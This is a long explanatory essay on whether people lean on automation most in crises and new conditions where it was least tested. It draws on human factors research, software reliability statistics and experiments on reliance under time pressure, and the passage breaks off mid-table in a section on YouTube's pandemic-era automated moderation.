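# Why reliance on automation peaks in the conditions where it was least tested

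## What exactly is being claimed?

Some researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, worry that people may rely most on automation in the emergencies and new situations where nobody has checked how it behaves. Automation is the use of machines or software to do work that people would otherwise do themselves, such as holding an aircraft at a set height, running an industrial plant or picking a route through traffic. Human factors researchers have studied what happens around automated systems in abnormal conditions since at least the early 1980s.

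A driver who knows her way to work hardly looks at her navigation app. One evening a flood closes the main road and half the side streets, and she relies on the app for every turn. Its maker tested the routes and arrival times mostly on dry days, so the app may well send her down a flooded lane.

The story contains three separate premises:

- **(A)** People rely on automation more in crises and new regimes than they do in ordinary times.
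- **(B)** Testing is thinnest in those same conditions.
- **(C)** The automation is likelier to fail there.

*Reliance* means the share of decisions or actions in a given situation that people leave to an automated system. For the driver, it is close to zero on the commute and close to one in the flood. Reliance describes behaviour, so she can distrust the app and still follow it because she has no better idea. *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance* similarly treats reliance as behaviour and over-reliance as accepting wrong advice. A *regime* is a set of conditions that tend to occur together, such as a calm market or a citywide blackout. The flood brings closed roads, stalled cars and thousands of drivers changing route at once. *Tested conditions* are the situations in which someone measured the system's performance before people depended on it. *Distribution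 shift* is a difference between the situations a system was built and tested on and those in which it is now used. Shifts vary in degree, and many are harmless, such as a repainted road sign that makes no difference to the route.

Any one of the premises can hold without the other two. Operators of a nuclear reactor depend wholly on its emergency shutdown system in an emergency, but engineers design and test it for emergencies, so A can be true while B and C are false. Nobody tests pocket calculators in earthquakes, but arithmetic doesn't change during an earthquake and people don't use calculators more often, so only B is true. If a carmaker tests lane-keeping software thoroughly in snow, finds that it fails, and warns drivers, who then switch it off when snow falls, only C is true.

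A and C together are enough to concentrate harm in crises, because a failure does damage only when someone is depending on the system. B matters because it means that good test results give no warning of this. Harm can rise even without A, if reliance stays the same while the failure rate climbs.

### Three patterns that look alike

Accounts of automation going wrong in a crisis often conflate three different situations. In one, people delegate more to the machine, as the driver does in the flood. Strictly speaking, only this situation fits premise A.

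In another, the machine hands control back to a person. An autopilot reaches its limits and disconnects, and a pilot who has been watching for hours must fly. The danger comes from how unready the pilot is. Reliance measured minute by minute would drop to nothing at the worst moment, the opposite of what premise A predicts.

Reliance can also stay level while conditions change. Lee and Seppelt, in *Human Factors in Automation Design*, describe the grounding of the cruise ship Royal Majesty. The ship lost its GPS signal, and the navigation system fell back on dead reckoning, which estimates position from speed and heading alone. For more than 24 hours the crew followed an electronic chart that showed the ship on its intended course while it drifted many miles away. They did not act on signs from boats in the area, lights on the shore or the changed colour of the water. There is no sign that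 the crew relied more on the chart because of the trouble, and the ship ran aground because they did not know about it.

The difference affects which remedies would work. A rule against delegating more in an emergency might have helped the driver, but it would not help the pilot, who already has the controls, or a crew that does not know an emergency has begun.

### Bainbridge's ironies

The classic argument in this literature is mostly about control returning from automation to people. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, made it in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a five-page paper about control rooms in process industries, with some examples from aircraft.

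The argument starts with a designer who considers human operators unreliable and so automates as much of their work as can be specified. The operator keeps the rest, which may be an arbitrary collection of tasks rather than ones chosen to suit people. In a plant, for example, normal running might be automatic while start-up and abnormal conditions stay manual. The operator must then watch the automation and take over when it goes wrong.

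People are poor at monitoring automated systems. Bainbridge cites laboratory studies of vigilance in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. An alarm can monitor the source instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm is broken. A worse difficulty is that the plant has a computer because it decides faster than a person and takes more variables into account, so no person can check its decisions as it makes them. The automation can also hide a fault by compensating when a quantity starts to drift, so that the trend shows only once it is beyond control.

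Operators also take over badly because they are out of practice. When experienced operators move a plant from one output level to another, they make few adjustments and the output settles smoothly, whereas under a novice it swings back and forth around the target. Physical skill decays without use, so an experienced operator who has spent a long time monitoring may now control the plant like a novice. Knowledge of how the plant behaves decays too, since people easily recall what they use often, and they acquire this knowledge only by acting and seeing the result. An operator taking over also needs to know what the plant is doing at that moment. Bainbridge remarks that manual operators might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process, but an operator summoned by an alarm doesn't have that time.

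Operators usually take over because something is wrong, so the task demands more skill than average from people who by then have less. Bainbridge therefore argues that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training, and calls this perhaps the final irony. Simulators help only to a degree, because trainers cannot simulate unknown faults and can at best teach general strategies for dealing with them. Bainbridge also reports a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have.

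Scattered studies support this argument, but it includes no estimate of how often takeovers fail. It also does not depend on premise A, because in Bainbridge's plants people rely on the automation in calm periods, and that reliance weakens the *fallback*, meaning the people, procedures or simpler systems that take over when automation stops.

Bainbridge's paper contains limited and mixed evidence on whether people delegate more under load. It reports a set of experiments by Ephrath and Young in which people controlled a single simple process better by hand, but an autopilot improved performance in a complex cockpit simulator. That suggests handing work over when busy can be the right choice, but it doesn't show that people make that choice. The paper also quotes a 1972 remark by H. W. Sinaiko that operators let the computer assign most tasks when loads were light but overrode it much more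 often when loads were heavy, which suggests that people may delegate less under load. Lee and Seppelt make the same point about delegation, but they cite Bainbridge for it, so they add no independent evidence.

The argument has held up. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* examined three domains where technology plays a critical role and found that the ironies remained even though the technology had become faster and more reliable. Others have since applied the same reasoning to AI agents, which are AI models that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks with limited human direction. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that automation leaves people least prepared for the cases where their oversight matters most, which are rare events and situations that demand deep familiarity. Friedrichsen, a practitioner, cautions in *AI and the ironies of automation*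 that any loss of skill among the people who supervise agents would not yet be visible, because most of them learned the work by doing it and had started using agents only months earlier. This warning is a forecast, though it fits the mechanism.

### Clumsy automation

Bainbridge also observed that automation can make the difficult parts of a job harder by taking away the easy parts. Earl Wiener coined the term *clumsy automation* for a closely related problem, in which automation helps most when workload is low and least when it is high, and may even add work at the busiest moments. *Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft* (Wiener, 1989) reports his three-year study of Boeing 757 crews at two US airlines. The pilots were enthusiastic about the aircraft in general but had mixed feelings about how its automation affected their workload.

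The standard example is the flight management system, the computer that can steer an airliner along a route the pilots have typed in. In level cruise, it takes over work when pilots already have little to do. Before landing, Lee and Seppelt explain, pilots have to divide their time between landing procedures, the radio and reprogramming the computer.

Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, asked Boeing 737-300 pilots to describe their problems with this system, and 135 replied. Fifty-four reports described trouble with data entry, most often because three slightly different versions of the software were in service, each requiring its own format. The system often rejected entries when pilots were short of time, and some of these rejections contributed to aircraft deviating from their assigned altitude. In another incident, air traffic control told a crew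 on final descent to hold altitude and turn 90 degrees left. The crew could not get the system out of its approach mode, tried two other modes without success, and eventually switched off all the automatic flight systems. Because pilots volunteered these reports, they show what kinds of trouble occur but are weak evidence of how often.

The escalation principle, which Woods and Sarter (1998) describe in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, gives a general reason to expect such timing. The greater the trouble in the underlying process, the more monitoring, communication and thinking people must do to cope with it. If operating the automation is itself work, that work tends to arrive when people are least able to take it on. The same report covers automation surprises, in which a system does something its operators neither expected nor understand, but automation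 can be clumsy without surprising anyone. A flight computer can do exactly what its designers intended and still require pilots to type at a bad moment.

The effect also occurs outside cockpits. *Cognitive consequences of clumsy automation on high workload, high consequence human performance* examines the introduction of a new computerised system in heart surgery operating rooms, where staff adapted both the system and their own tasks to get the work done.

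Clumsy automation is hard to reconcile with premise A, because the crew who switched everything off sensibly relied on automation less under pressure. But a crew can do this only if it has enough people to do the work by hand. Lee and Seppelt note that automation for open-ocean sailing has prompted cuts in ships' crews, which makes the easy part of the voyage easier and the work in port harder. A small crew in a busy harbour may have to depend on whatever automation it has, whether or not it wants to.

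### Automation bias and complacency

Discussions of over-reliance often use two other terms for behavior that can occur without a crisis. *Automation bias* is trusting a machine over contrary evidence, and *complacency* is ceasing to check it.

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes how the UK Post Office used a faulty accounting system for routine bookkeeping and wrongly prosecuted 736 people who ran local branches. Despite substantial evidence of errors in the system, people preferred to believe that hundreds of postmasters were thieves. The paper also describes the first fatal US accident involving Tesla's Autopilot, in 2016. The driver had been watching a film and had ignored several alerts to keep hands on the wheel. There was no emergency until the last moments, when the software failed to tell a white trailer from a bright sky.

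Pressure may still make matters worse. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experiments, found that complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention, and affects both experts and novices. An emergency creates many competing tasks, but so does a busy ordinary shift. And if people under load stop checking a machine that was already making the decisions, reliance as defined above has not changed. Kahn and colleagues write that time limits, workload and stress can increase or reduce automation bias. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), on people overseeing AI agents, notes that researchers understand less about how oversight changes when nothing signals that more scrutiny is necessary.

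A laboratory experiment shows that these errors can occur in undramatic conditions. In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka had 80 students perform a simplified flying task with 100 events to respond to, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Some had an automated aid that announced events and recommended actions. The aid failed to announce six events, and on six other occasions it gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, against 0.18 for students without it. They also followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although they knew that the instruments were always accurate and the aid was not. Students with the aid still performed better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68 without it. They also underestimated its reliability, guessing that it announced about 81 per cent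 of events when the true figure was 94.

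## How can a system pass its tests and still do most of its harm in a crisis?

Skitka gave every event in the flying task equal weight, so students with the automated aid scored higher even though it led them into some bad errors. In real work, some failures do far more harm than others, so a system that rarely fails can still do most of its damage in a few hours.

Four quantities describe each regime. Let *p* be the share of all decisions that arise in it, *r* the reliance on the system there, *f* the share of the delegated decisions that the system gets wrong, and *s* the average cost of a failure. Their product is the harm that the regime contributes per decision, and the sum over all regimes is the expected harm:

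expected harm = Σ p × r × f × s

Engineers already use sums of this kind. *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* (2020) adds up risk over hazards and classes of operating conditions, and revises the total when the environment changes. It relies on an *operational profile*, a list of how often each class of conditions occurs in use, which in effect combines *p* and *r* into one number. Separating them is useful here because *p* depends on the world, while *r* depends on what people do.

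### A worked example

In this example with invented numbers, a system makes 99 per cent of its decisions in calm conditions and 1 per cent in a crisis. A failure in the crisis does 20 times as much harm as a failure in calm conditions.

| | Calm | Crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Share of decisions (p) | 99% | 1% |
| Reliance (r) | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Failure rate (f) | 0.1% | 5% |
| Cost of a failure (s) | 1 | 20 |
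| Delegated decisions, per million decisions | 396,000 | 9,000 |
| Failures | 396 | 450 |
| Harm | 396 | 9,000 |

About 96 per cent of the harm and slightly more than half of the failures occur during the crisis, though only one in 45 delegated decisions is made then.

Rising reliance contributes least to the crisis's share of the harm. If people kept reliance at 0.4 throughout, the crisis would still cause about 91 per cent of the harm. If instead the system failed no more often in the crisis than in calm conditions, the crisis share would drop to 31 per cent, and if a crisis failure did no more harm than any other, it would drop to 53 per cent. Reliance matters least because it only slightly more than doubles, while the failure rate rises 50-fold and the harm per failure 20-fold. Reliance cannot exceed one, so it can rise by a large factor only if it starts low. Most of the harm could therefore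 fall in the crisis even if premise A were false. Rising reliance does increase the total harm, which is 9,396 in the table and would be 4,396 with reliance held at 0.4.

These totals include only the harm the system does. They leave out what happens to the decisions people keep for themselves, which matters a good deal.

### Why averages understate the problem

Suppose a manager knows only the averages. People delegate 40.5 per cent of decisions overall, and the system would fail on 0.149 per cent of decisions if it took every one of them. Multiplying the two gives 603 failures per million decisions, but the table has 846. The missing 243 are the *covariance* of reliance and failure rate, which measures how far the two rise and fall together:

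E[rf] = E[r]E[f] + Cov(r,f)

E is the average over all decisions. The covariance is positive in the example because people rely on the system most where it fails most. It is zero if either quantity stays constant. It is negative if people rely less on a system when it becomes unreliable, as drivers do when they switch off lane-keeping software in snow. The manager's estimate is then too high.

Dividing E[rf] by E[r] gives the *reliance-weighted failure rate*, the failure rate averaged over the occasions on which people use the system. In the example it is 0.21 per cent, about 40 per cent above the plain average of 0.149 per cent. This modest gap becomes much larger when cost is included, because cost also rises in the crisis. A manager who multiplied average reliance, average failure rate and average cost would expect a harm of 718 per million decisions, but the true figure is 13 times as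 large.

Reliability engineers use a similar measure. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) uses the probability that a system fails on a demand drawn at random from its operational profile, which is the distribution of demands it receives in use. If that profile is based on ordinary use, the probability will be wrong when people make different demands in a crisis.

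The same effect can occur inside a single regime. The formula treats all crisis decisions as alike, but people may hand the system only the hardest ones. It will then fail more often in use than it did on a fair sample of crisis cases.

### What a thousand tests can reveal

Suppose a tester runs the system on 1,000 cases drawn in proportion to how often each condition occurs, and passes it if it fails no more than three times. The system will fail about 1.5 times on average, so it will pass roughly 94 per cent of the time. A system that handled every crisis perfectly would fail about once in the same test, so the tester couldn't tell the two apart from one run.

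Only about 10 of the 1,000 cases come from the crisis. A system that fails on 5 per cent of crisis cases passes all 10 with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. If a system does pass all 10, the tester can say with 95 per cent confidence only that it fails on fewer than about 26 per cent of crisis cases. A system with that failure rate would still pass all 10 with probability 0.74¹⁰, or about 5 per cent.

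To lower that bound to 5 per cent, the tester needs 59 crisis cases without a failure, or about 5,900 tests in total if the sampling proportions stay the same. Showing that the system is as reliable in the crisis as in calm conditions takes about 3,000 crisis cases without a failure, or about 300,000 tests in total. Testers can need far fewer tests if they seek out rare conditions, but they have to know which conditions to look for.

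Sampling by use instead of by time helps a little. Crisis cases make up 2.2 per cent of the decisions people delegate, so a sample of 1,000 such decisions would contain about 22, and the chance of seeing no crisis failure would fall from 60 per cent to 32 per cent. If tests have already been run in the wrong proportions, *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) describes how to reweight the results to match the modelled frequency of each class of conditions. A tester could also weight them by reliance and by the harm each failure does. Reweighting corrects the proportions but adds no information. With 10 crisis cases, one failure more or less changes the estimated harm by 18,000 per million decisions, nearly twice the true total.

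An analyst who accounts for this ignorance would expect most of the harm to come from the crisis, even if the system passed every test. *Collective Risk Minimization* uses a standard rule that estimates the failure probability after *t* tests without a failure as 1/(t + 2). If the system in the example passes all 1,000 tests, 990 in calm conditions and 10 in the crisis, the rule gives a failure probability of 0.1 per cent in calm conditions and 8.3 per cent in the crisis. About 97 per cent of the expected harm then comes from the crisis. Much of that share reflects how little the analyst knows about the crisis, which a report that gave only the overall pass rate would hide.

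### Compared with what?

Whether people should rely on the system less depends on how it compares with the alternative in the same conditions. None of this settles that question, because crises are hard for people too. A surgeon or a dispatcher who did all the work by hand might also do most of their harm in a crisis.

If people fail on a share *h* of the crisis decisions they keep, and their failures cost as much as the system's, the harm per crisis decision is

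s × [r × f + (1 − r) × h]

More reliance lowers this sum when *f* is smaller than *h* and raises it when *f* is larger. In the example's 10,000 crisis decisions, the system fails 5 per cent of the time. If people fail 10 per cent of the time, raising reliance from 0.4 to 0.9 cuts total failures from 800 to 550, even though the system's own failures rise from 200 to 450. Anyone who counted only the system's failures would think things had got worse. If people fail just 2 per cent of the time, the same change raises total failures from 320 to 470.

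*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) contains an example that counts strongly against any blanket rule against relying on automation in an emergency. Littlewood and Strigini wrote that surgery by hand is prone to failure, so a moderately dependable robot would often reduce the risk, partly by allowing interventions that a human surgeon could not perform. In such a case *h* is close to one, and even a poor machine may be worth using.

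But people and the system have to be compared separately in calm and crisis conditions, because an average across both can favour the wrong one. Suppose that people in the invented example fail on 0.5 per cent of calm decisions and 2 per cent of crisis decisions. Overall, they fail more than three times as often as the system. Yet the system would do about 23 per cent more harm than people if it took every decision, because it fails more often than they do in the crisis, where each failure does the most harm. On these numbers, the best arrangement uses the system in calm conditions and people in the crisis.

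That arrangement assumes that *h* stays constant. Bainbridge's operators lose their skill while the automation does the work, so heavy reliance in calm periods may raise *h* in the crisis. A figure for human performance from before automation would then overstate how well the people who now have to take over will perform. The alternative may also be a simpler system instead of a person, or stopping, where that is safe.

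A system's average safety record can hide large differences between the conditions it operates in. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) describes a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body, of 50 million miles driven by Waymo's robotaxis between 2021 and 2024. Their crash rate was 68 per cent lower than that of human drivers in the same cities. It was 76 per cent lower in Phoenix and 35 per cent lower in San Francisco, but 4 per cent higher in Austin, partly because of the small sample there. These figures compare cities rather than calm and crisis, but an average could hide differences between calm and crisis in the same way.

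On its safety data page, Waymo compares its cars with human drivers, weighting the human crash rate by the areas where its cars drive. It cannot adjust for time of day, although crash rates are generally higher late at night, because the mileage data for human drivers are annual averages. Its cities have no appreciable snowfall, so the figures do not cover driving in snow by either its cars or humans. Analysts cited by Quartz in 2026 also point out that the cars travel only on urban roads mapped in advance. The data give good grounds for preferring these cars to an average driver on an ordinary day in those cities, but they do not establish which would be safer in a blizzard.

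### How much testing would be enough?

A tester can easily detect a 5 per cent failure rate with a few dozen crisis cases. Many safety-critical systems have to fail far less often than that, and confirming that they do would take more tests than anyone could run, even without testing each regime separately.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli consider a system that may fail with probability one in a billion during a 10-hour mission. If failures arrive at random at a constant rate, its mean time to failure is about 10 billion hours. A tester running one copy should expect to wait 1.14 million years for a single failure, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once. A useful test would take longer, because one failure gives a very imprecise estimate. The failure rate also changes in a crisis,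 and Butler and Finelli note that a changing rate would require even more testing.

The limit of one catastrophic failure per billion hours for a system in a civil aircraft is less extreme than it seems. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that it still leaves about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many such systems.

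Their own argument starts from the best news that a test can bring, which is no failures at all. Suppose an observer has no prior opinion about a program and sees it run for *t₀* hours without failing. Under the same assumption of a constant failure rate, the probability that it will run for another *t* hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After a system has run for 1,000 hours without failure, there is an even chance that it will last another 1,000, and only a 10 per cent chance that it will last another 9,000. Even odds of a billion hours without failure require a billion failure-free hours of testing. Prior knowledge can strengthen the conclusion, but an observer who tests for 1,000 hours and concludes that the median time to failure is a million hours must have more or less believed that before testing.

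Both papers examine ways around the problem, such as fixing each bug as it appears and extrapolating the improvement. In a program that Butler and Finelli analysed, the failure probability per input fell from 98 per cent after the first fix to 0.08 per cent after the sixth. If the trend continued, reaching their target would take 23 fixes, and finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years. Testing finds the bugs that cause frequent failures first, so each further improvement takes longer. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A bug that appears only in rare conditions will usually be among the last that ordinary testing finds.

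Another way is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let them vote. If each version fails on one input in a million, and they fail independently, two will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more coincident failures than they would have if the versions failed independently. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too. Voting did improve reliability in the experiments they cite, but by much less than it would have if failures were independent. If many of the hard inputs occur in a crisis, the backup versions will give the least protection then.

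Engineers in other fields can also test a part under more stress than it will ever meet. A beam that holds twice the expected load will normally hold the expected one. Littlewood and Strigini argue that software seldom allows this inference, because it fails on particular combinations of events and not when some measurable stress grows too large. They add that a program's reliability depends on its environment, and that nobody at the time knew how to test a program in one environment and predict its reliability in another. A good record in calm conditions is therefore weak evidence of how a system will perform in a crisis. Whether it does worse there is a separate empirical question.

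*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock 2016), a RAND Corporation study, applied the same statistics to self-driving cars. If *R* is the probability of driving one mile without a fatal failure, then *n* miles without such a failure support that reliability with confidence C = 1 − Rⁿ. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that self-driving cars match the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles would therefore take 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the cars' death rate to within 20 per cent would take 8.8 billion miles, or some 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so a few million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the cars match the American injury rate.

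Waymo's cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, almost exactly the distance in the first calculation. The company reports 95 per cent fewer crashes with serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance, about 3 instead of the 58 implied by the human rate. This is strong evidence about serious crashes as a group. Kalra and Paddock asked what test-driving could prove before a company released its cars to the public, whereas Waymo's miles come from the cities where it runs its ride-hailing service, so its record does not contradict their finding.

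Showing that a car is safe in one condition can take far more ordinary driving than showing that it is safe overall. If a condition makes up 1 per cent of all driving, showing that the car meets the same death rate there would take 27.5 billion miles of ordinary driving, of which 275 million would fall in that condition. If human drivers die more often there, the car has a less demanding standard to match and needs proportionally fewer miles, but a condition ten times as deadly would still require 2.75 billion miles of ordinary driving.

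Later work has refined the statistics without removing the difficulty. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) revisits the RAND question with explicit prior beliefs, and warns that no single pessimistic assumption is safe for every purpose, because one that is cautious for one question can be too optimistic for another. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) deals with records that leave it unclear which kinds of failure occurred, as records of a crisis may well do. It calculates the confidence under each possibility and accepts the lowest.

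Littlewood and Strigini returned to their argument in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* in 2011. They thought its basic message still held, but accepted that cheaper computing now let engineers simulate very long tests. The question then is whether engineers can trust the simulated test and the program that marks the answers right or wrong. They also objected to readers who said they had set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can establish, because the limit depends on the system and the evidence available about it.

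One response is to design the rest of the system so that nobody has to depend on a reliability figure that can't be proven. A 1993 paper cites guidance for the British nuclear industry under which engineers could never assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. A plant that needs better protection must get it from separate safety mechanisms.

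## Do people and organisations rely on automation more under pressure?

The worked example assumed that people leave 40 per cent of decisions to a system in calm conditions and 90 per cent in a crisis. In most experiments on time pressure, reliance rose, but only by small amounts. Organisations can increase their reliance much more, because they can hand a whole class of decisions to software overnight.

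Premise A is that people and organisations rely on automation more under pressure, so supporting it requires measuring their reliance both with and without pressure. Several well-known cases include only the measurement under pressure. They show that people depended heavily on a system in an emergency, but those people may have depended on it just as heavily before.

### Short deadlines

Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009), in *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, had people look for targets in a simulated drone task with an automated aid, and varied the time available and the aid's reliability. People with less time were more likely to depend on the aid. This improved their overall performance when the aid was highly reliable and worsened it when the aid was unreliable. Greater reliance is therefore not a mistake in itself, and Rice and colleagues suggest time pressure as a possible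 remedy for people who ignore good automation.

More recently, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, showed 129 people pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds and asked whether each pair showed the same person. Participants answered, saw the answer of a simulated facial recognition system that they knew was right 92.3 per cent of the time, and answered again. They changed their answer on 17.7 per cent of trials after seeing the faces for two seconds and on 14.8 per cent after ten seconds.

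More than half of that increase probably arose because people who had only two seconds made more mistakes at first, so they disagreed with the system more often and had more occasions to give way. The reported accuracy figures imply that people disagreed with the system on roughly 39 per cent of trials when they had two seconds and 35 per cent when they had ten. They gave way in about 45 per cent of those disagreements when rushed and 42 per cent when not. Both changes count as reliance as defined here, but only the higher rate of giving way when they disagreed suggests that people became more willing to defer.

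It is less clear whether pressure makes people accept more bad advice. Hua and colleagues found no significant increase, but the system made only two errors in each time condition, too few to rule out an increase. In an earlier version of the experiment, with an easier set of faces, time pressure had no significant effects on the use of the system.

Experts under pressure also moved towards a machine's answer. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI model's estimate on the screen. Half of the images came with a time limit. The measure of reliance was

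|final − first| / (|final − advice| + |final − first|)

Reliance is zero when an expert keeps their first estimate and one when they adopt the AI's. An expert who first said 20 per cent, saw the AI's estimate of 40 and settled on 30 would score 0.5. Average reliance was 0.48 without time pressure and 0.54 with it.

This experiment is unusually relevant here because the AI was used partly outside the conditions it was tested in. It was trained on one set of breast cancer images, and many of the test images came from other collections. Its output contained substantial errors on about half of them. In about 7 per cent of the assisted assessments, an expert who had been right without the AI followed it to a wrong answer. Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, but it made the resulting estimates less accurate.

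However, an expert who simply sees an image differently two weeks later also scores above zero on this measure. Hurried estimates probably vary more from one occasion to the next, so some of the rise from 0.48 to 0.54 may be noise. Rosbach and colleagues also fitted a regression, which gave the AI's estimate more weight under time pressure, but noisier first estimates would raise that weight too.

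A luggage-screening experiment supports premise A less well. In *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, Rieger and Manzey (2020) gave people 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect an X-ray, either alone or with a decision aid of high or low reliability. When the aid's advice came before the inspection, time pressure hurt performance, as it did for people working alone. If people had relied much more on the reliable aid when rushed, it should have protected their performance. When the advice came after the inspection, time pressure did not hurt the performance of people with an aid. Hua's participants also saw the system's verdict after deciding for themselves, and their final accuracy also fell only slightly under pressure. When advice arrives may therefore matter as much as the deadline.

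### Hard questions and unpredictable ones

A crisis also brings harder questions, and people rely on advice more when a question is hard. Bogert, Schecter and Watson (2021), in *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence*, ran three experiments with a total of 1,500 people. Participants guessed how many people were in a photograph, received advice and guessed again. The advice was labelled as coming either from an algorithm trained on 5,000 images or from the average guess of 5,000 people. The researchers measured the *weight on advice*, which is how far a participant moved from the first guess towards the advice, as a share of the distance between the two.

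In the first experiment, people put between 0.08 and 0.15 more weight on advice for hard photographs than for easy ones, depending on the statistical model. Labelling the advice as an algorithm's added a further 0.036 on hard photographs, beyond the label's effect on easy ones, and this addition was almost the same in the other two experiments. So difficulty mainly made people rely more on advice whatever its source, with only a small extra effect for algorithms. Bogert and colleagues also cite earlier work in which difficulty either had no effect on people's preference for algorithms or reduced it.

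The strongest evidence against the claim that people rely on automation more under pressure comes from experiments on uncertainty. Across nine studies with 4,820 participants, Dietvorst and Bharti (2020), in *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains*, found that people were less likely to use the best possible algorithm when outcomes were harder to predict. Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?* reports that participants in some of the studies chose between their own forecasts and those of an algorithm that always followed the best available strategy. As uncertainty grew, more of them chose their own forecasts, even when they recognised that the algorithm did better on average.

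Dietvorst and Bharti's explanation is that people care less about each further unit of error. Missing by 2 rather than 0 feels like a bigger difference than missing by 12 rather than 10. Suppose an algorithm always misses by 5, while a person is exactly right half the time and misses by 12 the other half. The person's average error is 6, which is worse. But if displeasure grows with the square root of the error, the algorithm causes 2.24 units of displeasure every time and the person only 1.73 on average, so someone with these preferences will choose the person. In a very uncertain situation, no algorithm can offer a good chance of a perfect answer, so people gamble on their own judgement.

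If this carries over to emergencies, people facing a new disease or a collapsing market would trust a model less than usual. But the participants weren't under a deadline, which would have made it harder to forecast for themselves.

### Experiments with language models

Language models complicate this because using one takes time. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) gave 393 people either 10 or 30 minutes to read seven documents about a water contamination dispute and write an essay recommending a decision. Some could use a chatbot throughout, some only in the first or last third of their time, and some not at all. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o, which is now an old model. Essays earned points mainly for valid arguments drawn from the documents.

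| Access to the chatbot | Essay score, 10 minutes | Essay score, 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| First third only | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Last third only | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| None | 2.75 | 5.76 |

With 10 minutes, people who had the chatbot from the start did significantly better than those who received it late, although their lead over people with no chatbot could be due to chance. With 30 minutes, the order reversed. The individual gaps were not significant, but the change in pattern between the two deadlines was.

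Early access to a chatbot therefore seems more useful in a hurry, which gives people a reason to rely on it more. This finding does not show that they do, because the experimenters decided who could use the chatbot and when. Among people with access throughout, those in a hurry were less likely to write essays whose wording overlapped with the chatbot's, which is a rough sign of reliance. The figures were 64 per cent for those in a hurry and 85 per cent for those with more time. Where there was overlap, it covered about half of the essay under either deadline.

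People may accept a model's output unchecked when a task exceeds what they can process, according to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), which is a reason to expect more reliance under load. But *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) points out that tight deadlines push people towards shallow thinking even when they have no AI, and this can look like over-reliance. An experiment can only tell the two apart if it includes a group without AI.

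### What could reconcile these findings

Most of these results fit an account in which people compare the machine with themselves. A short deadline makes the person's judgement worse but not the machine's, so deferring becomes more attractive. Uncertainty makes both worse, and people may still hope that their own judgement will turn out to be exactly right. Hua's data support the first half of this account. Participants changed their first answer to match the system on 30 per cent of trials when they had called it a guess, and on about 7 per cent when they had called it definite. The pathologists relied less on the AI if they had more experience or more confidence in their unaided estimates.

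How much people rely on automation under pressure also depends on how much effort it takes to delegate. Accepting a verdict that appears on the screen takes no effort, but people have to write a question for a chatbot or type entries into a flight computer. In the chatbot experiment, 38 per cent of the people who received access late in a 10-minute task reported that they could not use the chatbot effectively. The effort of delegating may also explain Sinaiko's remark that operators overrode their computer more when loads were heavy.

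On this account, reliance should rise most when people are short of time, think the machine still works and can accept its answer with one click. It should fall when they can see that conditions have changed and have time to act for themselves. A real crisis often combines a short deadline with great uncertainty, and none of these experiments varied the two separately. We would learn more from an experiment that did than from another study of deadlines alone.

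### Why organisations extend automation in an emergency

An organisation can become far more dependent on software without anyone in it trusting the software more. Staff may be absent or have more cases than they can handle. Some decisions are needed faster than people can make them, as in air defence or electronic markets, where a trader in 2010 left a very large sale to an algorithm. Sometimes the normal procedure has stopped and managers see software as the only replacement.

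In March 2020, platforms sent many of their content reviewers home because of COVID-19. YouTube's software already flagged most of the videos that the company removed, but reviewers normally checked them first. The company announced that software would now remove more videos without that check. Google's transparency reports show what followed, in rounded figures:

| | January to March 2020 | April to June 2020 |
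|---|---|---|
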